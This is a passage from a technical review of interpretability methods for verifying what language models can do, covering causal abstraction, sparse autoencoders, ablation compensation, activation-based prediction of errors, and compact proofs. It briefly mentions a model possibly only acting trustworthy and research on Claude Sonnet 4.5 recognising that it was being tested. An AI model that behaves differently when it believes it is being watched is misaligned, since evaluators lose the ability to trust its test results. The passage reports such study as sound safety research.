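The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the task Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, which is to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Their algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks the right one. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It was also high on two small trained models that had not learned the task.

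This is a serious failure for a test of mechanism, because it yields an algorithm for a capability that the model doesn't have. Linear maps did much better. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, coming close to perfect only at the end of training. Non-linear maps have limits in practice too. On a simpler task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% whichever map the researchers tried, probably because the map was too small.

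One reply is that linear maps suit language models, so the restriction to them should stay. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. This supports current practice, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss a counterexample. Sutter and colleagues compare the dispute over maps to the older one over probes, in which a flexible probe can memorise labels that have nothing to do with the model. As with probes, it helps to apply the map to an untrained copy of the network and distrust it if it succeeds there too.

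### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label each feature, then scored each label by how well it predicted which words in new examples activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

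The random networks could not predict text, so they had no capabilities for the features to explain. A random network still usually turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "trainers", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores for these descriptions fell to about chance.

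The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random networks. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore blame the scores rather than the autoencoders, and do not deny that some features reflect what a model has learned.

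Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give more reason to doubt the autoencoders themselves in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mostly the most common features, so a list of the features they find in a language model may omit those behind a rarely used capability.

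They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These did about as well as ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

The editing result weakens the case for inferring from a successful edit that the autoencoder divides the activation into the same units as the model does. It is less of a problem for the Dallas experiment, where the changed answer is evidence of an intermediate step whether or not "Texas" is one of the model's own basic units.

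### Components that compensate

Ablation can mislead because other parts of a network may compensate for the one researchers remove. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. One was the layer's direct contribution $c$ to the score of the model's preferred answer. The other was how far the score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. If later layers respond by adding $r$ to the score, then

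$$\text{fall in score}=c-r$$

For ablations in the middle of the network, $r$ was about 70% of $c$. A layer that contributed 2.0 to the score would therefore seem to contribute only 0.6. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, whose contributions increased. The rest came from late MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's score and reduced it less after the ablation.

Wang and colleagues, who had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, and its cause remains unclear. Regardless of the cause, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and even weaker evidence that a model cannot do something without it. Also measuring components' direct contributions helps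 reveal the compensation.

Layers also counteract one another without outside interference. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's running total. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposites, averaged about −0.2. For two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, it would almost never fall below −0.1.

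The researchers suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. If so, a feature that an autoencoder finds at one layer may be gone by the next, and its presence does not show that the model used it to reach the answer. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2, so its conclusions may not apply to newer models.

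### How much remains unexplained

A correct explanation may still leave out much of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and note that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

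These figures measure different things, so combining them would not give the percentage of a model that researchers understand. The figure of a quarter is also a judgement by the people who built the method, about prompts they chose. Still, it means the published case studies are not representative of what happens when someone traces an arbitrary prompt.

The missing part of an explanation matters most when it concerns unusual inputs. If a model adds correctly but researchers describe a circuit that misses the carry in sums like 56 + 44, the circuit would still match the model on about 95.5% of sums while being wrong on every sum of that kind. Barez and colleagues warn that components outside a circuit may handle such edge cases. Average agreement is therefore weak evidence of how far a capability extends, unless researchers also report where the explanation fails.

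### Stricter tests

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, responded by setting out axioms that an interpretation should satisfy. They divide the network into steps and require a simpler description of each one. They also require two translations, one from activations to the values in the description and one back again. There are four main requirements, each of which may fail on a small, stated share of inputs:

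1. After any number of steps, translating the network's activation gives the value that the description predicts from the original input.
2. Each step, taken alone, turns the values it receives into the values that the description predicts.
3. If researchers replace all the steps up to some point with the description, and translate the result back into an activation, the network still gives the same output.
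4. The same holds if they replace only one step.

Suppose a description of how a network adds 27 and 35 says that an early step computes the carry. The network's activation after that step should then translate to "carry 1". If researchers replace that activation with the reverse translation of "carry 1", the network should still answer 62.

The replacement tests check whether the description is incomplete. A translated activation contains only what the description mentions, so if the output stays the same, anything the description left out was unnecessary for those inputs. However, later layers might compensate for a faulty replacement, so a wrong description could still pass. The first two requirements help catch this because they compare internal values as well as outputs.

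The axioms do not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for each XOR circuit that passed a test much like the second requirement. The axioms alone also do not solve the problem of unrestricted maps, because a complicated enough translation could do the computing itself. Researchers still need a reason to limit the translations they allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues framework, also from 2025, is more useful for choosing between explanations that have passed the same tests. Its criteria, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science, include whether an explanation is simple and whether it unifies different observations. These are sensible reasons to prefer one explanation, but they may not be enough to choose one. In the XOR experiments, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one candidate. Barez and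 colleagues consider the framework largely conceptual and propose a set of measurements instead.

Their proposal has five dimensions, including attribution faithfulness, completeness and stability. Attribution faithfulness measures whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Stability is whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt. A stability test would reveal that an explanation is not unique if repeated searches returned different circuits, but a method could pass the test by returning the same wrong circuit every time.

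Causal validity asks whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. If $M$ is the model's performance, $M_{-S}$ is its performance without the components $S$, and $M_S$ is its performance with only those components working normally, then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_S}{M}$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 27% when a circuit is removed, the circuit's necessity is 0.7, the fraction of accuracy lost. But other components can compensate for the missing circuit. If they restored 70% of the loss, a circuit responsible for all of the original performance would have a necessity of only 0.3. A low value may therefore mean that the circuit is wrong, or that it is right and has a backup.

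The last dimension, human interpretability, includes a test of whether people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately with the explanation than without it. This measure is closest to what an evaluator wants, because an explanation that passes has already improved someone's judgement about untested cases. The test is expensive because it needs human participants.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every method with simple baselines, such as random directions and individual neurons. These comparisons would help expose the problem that Korznikov and colleagues found. An untrained copy of the network, as used by Heap and colleagues, is another baseline worth adding. The framework sets no passing score on any dimension, so two groups could apply it to the same circuit and still disagree about whether the explanation is good enough.

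### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing explanations that could meet such standards. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He argues that understanding is most valuable when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be trustworthy or only acting that way. His team has tried training networks in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits smaller and easier to check thoroughly.

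If this programme succeeded, it would be the most useful for verifying capabilities. A complete account would leave no pathway unexamined, so it could support claims that a model lacks a capability and claims about how it behaves on untested inputs. But the networks with sparse weights are far less capable than the models that companies release, and thoroughly explaining a sparse network does not verify anything about a released model.

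Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team now judges its work by progress on proxy tasks. These are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for larger safety problems. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. They did not need a complete account of the model to learn something about how far to trust the test results.

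On this approach, it matters less whether an explanation is unique. Researchers trust a method if it detects or predicts something more accurately than simpler methods, and they can measure how often it errs. This is enough to support many claims that a capability is present. But the error rate may be different for models or tasks unlike the proxies, and a good detection rate cannot rule out a capability that works through an unfamiliar mechanism.

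Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team would put less emphasis on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that would be useful sooner. The team had found complete explanations difficult and had made more progress translating activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. For now, they are better suited to helping evaluators choose which capabilities to test than to certifying the results.

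## Predicting success on untested inputs from internal activity

An explanation of a mechanism can be useful to an evaluator even if it is neither unique nor complete, as long as it helps predict when the model will succeed. But it has to predict better than simpler methods that don't require tracing the mechanism, such as extrapolating from earlier results or checking how much probability the model gave its own answer.

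### Checking new answers against a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a model solves familiar problems helps to predict which unfamiliar ones it will get wrong. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of the mechanism:

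- **Names.** This is the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, which is to give the name that isn't repeated. The internal variable is whether the right name came first or second.
- **Prices.** The model decides whether a price lies between two others. The variables are the two comparisons.
- **Countries.** The model names the country a city is in. The variable is the country.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option.
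- **Harry Potter.** The model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the books, and succeeds if it does not identify a passage from them. The variable is whether it refuses.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the method. For example, they wrote the names in Chinese, used a different currency sign, or labelled the exam options "Alfa" and "Bravo". They deliberately picked changes that caused errors, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 98% to 71%.

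Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that an answer is probably right if the model reached it in the same way as its correct answers to familiar problems. For the names task, it works as follows:

1. Use interchange interventions on familiar sentences to find the part of the model's activations that holds the position of the right name.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence, such as one with Chinese names, and save that part. Suppose that the right name comes first.
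3. Insert the saved state while the model processes a familiar sentence in which Mary comes first, John comes second, and Mary is repeated. The model would normally answer "John". If the saved state means "first", it should now answer "Mary".
4. Repeat this with other familiar sentences and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

If $b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the familiar sentences and $x$ is the unfamiliar one, the score is

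$$f(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{v\leftarrow x}(b_i)=A_{v\leftarrow x}(b_i)\big]$$

This score is the interchange accuracy for a single source input. If the state from the unfamiliar sentence has the predicted effect in nine out of ten familiar sentences, the score is 0.9.

Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't insert anything. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the same part of the activations. On a new input, they use the probability of the classifier's top choice as the score. A 99% probability for "first" suggests a correct answer, while a split of 55% "first" and 45% "second" suggests the answer may be wrong. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

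Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore the mechanism. The first, output confidence, is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. The second, a correctness probe, is trained on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using the activations at the last prompt token, whether or not the model uses the information there.

They measured each method by AUC-ROC, also called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer $x^-$, with ties counting as half:

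$$\text{AUC}=P\big(f(x^+)>f(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(f(x^+)=f(x^-)\big)$$

Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for three of the tasks, using the best version of output confidence for each.

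| Prompts | Output confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

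No method was consistently best on familiar prompts, but counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten cases on the altered prompts. The correctness probe's score on prices fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when only the currency sign changed, so it had evidently learned something tied to the familiar format. Value probing was erratic, beating output confidence on the new currency sign (0.777) but not on Chinese names (0.611).

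A further experiment on countries varied the size of the change. The prompt contained two example cities with their country, and the researchers changed which country the examples came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and output confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of output confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The internal method therefore did better than output confidence when the model made more errors, which is when an evaluator would most want an advantage.

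However, counterfactual simulation requires researchers to run the model on the new input before they can estimate whether its answer is right, so it saves them only the work of checking the answer. For names and prices, checking is easy because they already have an algorithm that gives the correct answer. The method would save more work on questions whose answers are hard to check.

The method can also miss confident mistakes. For countries, it checks whether the saved state reproduces the model's own answer in other prompts, so a model that firmly represents Lagos as a city in Ghana would pass. The high scores suggest that few errors in this experiment were of this kind, but they might be common in a model with many false beliefs. The researchers also did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because doing so needed too much computation.

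### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to predicting behaviour on untested inputs. They examined models only on familiar data and predicted how the models would treat a kind of input absent from their training.

They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if the totals match:

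$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`, but they disagree about `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings of this last kind, so a model could learn either rule and classify all of it correctly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds seen in training, and no further testing on such strings could have shown which rule it had learned.

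The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many others fell in between.

To predict from familiar strings whether a model would reject misordered ones, Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head attended at the end of a string. Some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. The counting rule doesn't require this distinction. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the misordered strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of those strings had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

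A model's number of layers, number of heads and penalty on large weights predicted its success better than its attention pattern did, but only when the predictor had seen other models with the same settings. When the researchers fitted predictors on some models and tested them on others, a formula using only these three settings had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention pattern. For combinations of depth and penalty that it had not seen, the formula fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the attention pattern still reached 0.73.

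The researchers next tested whether these heads were carrying out the nesting rule. They forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, which removed the pattern. In models whose heads focused on the offending positions in misordered strings, this made the models follow the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect. But in models with another type of head, which focused on the remaining positions in those strings, it made the models follow the rule *more* closely. This second type was also more common in models that nested, even though it interfered with nesting.

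This finding holds when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the misordered strings. When the researchers instead sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a real prediction could use, disabling either type tended to weaken nesting. About a quarter of the heads that showed the interfering pattern on familiar strings switched to the helpful pattern on the misordered ones. The heads that allowed the prediction therefore only partly overlapped with the heads that interfered.

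A second experiment, on 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, separates prediction from cause more clearly. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while a model that follows the sentence's structure moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does". Both rules gave the same questions for the training sentences. The presence of an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted whether a model would follow the structural rule on new ones, with an AUC of 0.76. Disabling such heads changed the models' choices on the new sentences by less than one percentage point.

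So an internal sign can be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies link red hair to a different response to painkillers without claiming that the hair causes it. They suggest that the interfering heads may be a by-product of learning to nest. Similarly, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes in language models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones at places where interventions had no effect.

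Conversely, Huang and colleagues found states in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it later makes a mistake. A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence for a claim about how a model works, and a confirmed mechanism does not guarantee good predictions, so both need testing.

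An ablation on familiar data may not show which parts of a model matter on other inputs. Removing the attention patterns from the bracket models lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on the misordered strings.

### A competition on olympiad problems

Both studies used much simpler tasks than the ones people want predictions for. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) describes a competition that uses olympiad-style mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed if someone rephrases the problem, renames its variables, adds irrelevant facts or introduces typing errors. Some changes make the problem impossible, and the model should then notice that no solution exists.

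The score is the share of cases classified correctly on problems the organisers keep secret. Entrants can use token probabilities and other output statistics as well as activations, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that activations are more informative than outputs. In the organisers' trial with one small model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier that tracked the model's uncertainty as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

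The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reports one entrant team's scores on the smaller validation sets. Whenever two of the models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness seemed to the team to depend more on the problem than on the model. They therefore trained probes on a model's activations to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem, and predicted that problems needing less reasoning would be robust.

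On 34 public examples, the probes were right 28 times. Predictions based on the length of the problem's text were right 24 times, and constant guesses for each model were right 18 times. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the team had used the same examples to decide that easier problems should count as robust. On the hidden validation sets, the advantage over constant guesses was small, with 10 of 14 right instead of 9 in one track and 14 of 21 instead of 12 in the other. The team used constant guesses for the largest model, which accounted for 11 of those 21 cases, because they could not load it.

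The relation also reversed on another collection of problems, where harder problems were more robust and the probes' AUC was 0.35. When the researchers pushed one model's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's output changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not. This probe, too, seems to detect a sign of difficulty that the model may not be using, although the researchers tried only one layer and one strength of intervention.

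Ishraq and colleagues also raise a problem of construct validity. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes the task as telling which AI truly understands a problem. But the label "spurious" requires only that one type of rewrite lower accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. In the few olympiad problems the team could examine, the type that led to the label was most often the one that made the problem impossible. A model can have a sound method for the original problem but fail to check whether a new premise contradicts the others. In a separate test on impossible problems, one of the competition's models missed the contradiction in all 274 attempts.

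Small datasets make it easy to overrate a prediction method. The organisers' probe was right 58% of the time on its best layer, but the average across layers was 50.1%. When the team chose the layer without using the test examples, accuracy was 55%. The team's own most promising early method had an AUC of 0.87 on public data but got 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

### When looking inside beats output confidence

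Larger comparisons suggest that the advantage of internal signals depends on the kind of mistake a model makes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with several output-based measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while the output-based measures had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64. A model that has learned a misconception gives the wrong answer confidently, so its confidence cannot be used to detect the error. On three ordinary question sets, asking one model how likely its answer was to be true (AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95) worked about as well as probing its activations (0.91 to 0.97).

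The probes that did well on misconceptions learned from answers that someone first had to label true or false. In other cases, activations predicted correctness only weakly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.59 for activations just before Google's Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.62 for the model's adjusted output confidence.

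A model can also learn to state its confidence more accurately, but like other trained predictors, this is less reliable on unfamiliar questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the trained confidence matched a model's accuracy on questions similar to those in its training. On dissimilar questions, it instead matched how consistently the model gave the same answer, so a model that made the same mistake every time would still state high confidence.

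Internal activations can also help predict success before a model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on these early activations predicted success on mathematics and programming problems substantially better than surface features of the question, such as its length. Such predictions could save a great deal of computation by sending each problem to the model most likely to solve it. A single feature may also indicate failure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found a feature in GPT-2 small that was about 56 times as active in 61 failed attempts at the names task as in 239 successful ones. This large difference is a good lead, but it needs to be confirmed on new attempts because there were thousands of features to choose from.

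### From single answers to a capability

A method does not directly show whether a model has a capability, even if it predicts very well which answers will be right. AUC measures only how well the method's scores rank right answers above wrong ones, so the method could have a perfect AUC on a model that is right 99% of the time or on one that is right 10% of the time.

To estimate a success rate, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off and accept the answers that score above it. Suppose the predictor accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $u$ of wrong ones. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the share it accepts overall is

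$$q=t\,p+u\,(1-p)$$

which gives

$$p=\frac{q-u}{t-u}$$

If the predictor accepts 90% of correct answers ($t=0.9$) and 20% of wrong ones ($u=0.2$) on familiar inputs, and it accepts 76% of answers to a new kind of question, the estimated success rate is 80%. But if the predictor is worse at spotting errors on the new questions, so that $u$ is really 0.5, the true rate is 65%. The evaluator can find this out only by marking some of the new answers, which is a behavioural test. The predictor may still reduce how many answers need marking.

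The predictor would also raise many false alarms with a model that is usually right. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but with the new currency sign the model was right 91% of the time. At that accuracy, a hypothetical predictor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would flag 72 of the 90 wrong answers and 182 of the 910 right ones in every 1,000, so most of its warnings would be mistaken.

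A model that fails on a prompt, as predicted, may still have the capability. For example, if it misjudges prices only when the currency sign is unfamiliar, replacing the sign with a dollar sign may be enough to make it succeed.

The predictors also differ in how much researchers must already know.

| Predictor | Needed beforehand | Needed for each new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Access to token probabilities | The model's answer |
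| Correctness probe | Examples of right and wrong answers | Activations on the new input |
| Value probing | A proposed algorithm and the place where the model holds its variable | Activations on the new input |
| Counterfactual simulation | The same, with familiar inputs the model gets right | The model's answer and many extra runs |
| Attention pattern in bracket models | The competing rules, and many similar models to check the pattern against | The new model's activations on familiar inputs |

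*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes to reduce these demands by ranking performance on a new kind of data using only circuits traced on the original kind. This would suit an evaluator with no examples of the new data, but a ranking does not give the success rate.

Knowing the competing rules in advance may be the hardest requirement to meet. In the bracket experiment, 18 of the single-layer models accepted misordered strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, following neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. Li and colleagues had not designed the task around this rule and discovered it from the models' answers to the new strings.

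## Proving what a model can and cannot do

A proof that covers every input in a defined set holds even if the model follows a rule that nobody thought to list. The simplest such proof is to run the model on every input, which is feasible for the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers but for few much larger sets. A vocabulary of $v$ tokens allows $v^k$ inputs of $k$ tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

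Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model's mechanism to shorten the proof. They write a program that reads the model's weights and returns a number, and they prove mathematically that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model then proves a minimum accuracy for that model. In a later version of the method, the program $V$ reads both the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$, and must satisfy

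$$V(\theta,\pi)\le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

for every $\pi$, including false ones. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it untrue.

A program that always returned 0 would meet this requirement, but its guarantee would be vacuous. A program that ran the model on every input would also meet it and would return the exact accuracy, but it would need an enormous amount of computation. With a good explanation, researchers should be able to write a program that runs quickly and returns a number close to the true accuracy. They measure the length of the proof by the program's running time.

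### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head, and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them, which on average were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, then adds to the output scores according to those weights. There is also a direct route from the last number to the output, but it has little effect. The weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and hardly at all on its position. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so number $t_i$ gets a weight of roughly

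$$w_i=\frac{e^{1.236\,t_i}}{\sum_j e^{1.236\,t_j}}$$

If the input is 12, 40, 41, 7, then 41 gets about 77% of the head's attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. Attending to any number above about 7 raises that number's output score more than any other number's, so the model answers 41.

To shorten the proof, the researchers first used the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. They proved that the model is right on an input if it is right on a set of related inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (12, 40, 41, 7), the related inputs include (12, 12, 41, 7) and (40, 40, 41, 7). The program checks these related inputs, allowing for the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is, instead of with the fourth power. This cut the computation by a factor of about four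 million and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

A shorter proof has to rely on how the attention works. Numbers well below the largest get so little weight that it hardly matters which ones they are, so the program can consider them all together, as if each did as much harm as the worst of them. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%.

Even that figure depends on how the researchers combined worst cases. Suppose that one part of the network adds $y$ to a score and another part subtracts $y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives −10, because the first minimum occurs at $y = 0$ and the second at $y = 10$. The researchers avoided much of this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the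 guarantee would have been 34.9%.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The output is a weighted average, and order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers also get little attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | Attention scores also follow one dominant pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
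| Simplified attention, cheapest error bound | The same, with a cruder limit on departures from the pattern | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

A guarantee of 70.2% means that the program could not rule out failure on the other 29.8% of inputs, not that the models fail on them. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores followed the dominant pattern more closely, as one would expect if tightness partly measures how faithful the explanation is.

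Proofs save much more computation on longer inputs. Running the model on every list of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Testing a random sample is a better way to estimate average accuracy alone. A few hundred correct answers would support a higher accuracy figure than most of these proofs do, with a small chance of error. The main advantage of a proof is that it also covers inputs a sample might miss. Because the program bounds accuracy on separate groups of inputs, researchers can work out a guarantee for a different mixture of inputs, including one an adversary has chosen.

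The same approach could in principle prove that a model cannot do a task. Gross and colleagues expect that swapping minima and maxima in their arguments would give upper limits on accuracy. An upper limit close to zero would prove that the model, with its current weights, cannot do the task in that input format. It would not show what the model could do after further training.

### Why small errors compound

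The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. In the simplified account of attention, larger numbers get higher scores, and a small remainder looks like noise. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder never changes the difference between two numbers' scores by more than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder has little effect.

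The difficulty is to prove this without calculating the remainder in full, which would take the time that the shorter proof is supposed to save. The remainder is the product of four matrices, tables of numbers that transform one vector into another. If matrix $A_i$ can stretch a vector by at most a factor of $s_i$, then the product can stretch it by at most

$$s_1s_2s_3s_4$$

Here the factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and they give a limit of about 43 on the change in score, more than 20 times the true maximum. The change could reach this limit only if each matrix mapped the vector it stretches most to the vector that the next matrix stretches most.

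A quicker way of limiting each factor gives 2,732, more than six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63. With a limit that large, the program could not prove that the model uses the size of the numbers at all. Multiplying out the matrices before applying the stretching limit gives 10.7, and the best method the researchers tried gives 5.7, still about three times the true value.

When Gross and colleagues filled the four matrices with random values of similar size, the largest change in score was about 1.3. So errors without any pattern mostly cancel, but that does not prove that the errors in a particular network do. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel. If so, the method faces a serious obstacle, because even a correct account of the network's important parts might not lead to a useful guarantee.

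### Harder tasks and larger networks

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLPs, which are harder to summarise because they are not linear. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition describes what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related network that adds modulo 59. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, much as a student does by adding up thin rectangles:

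$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

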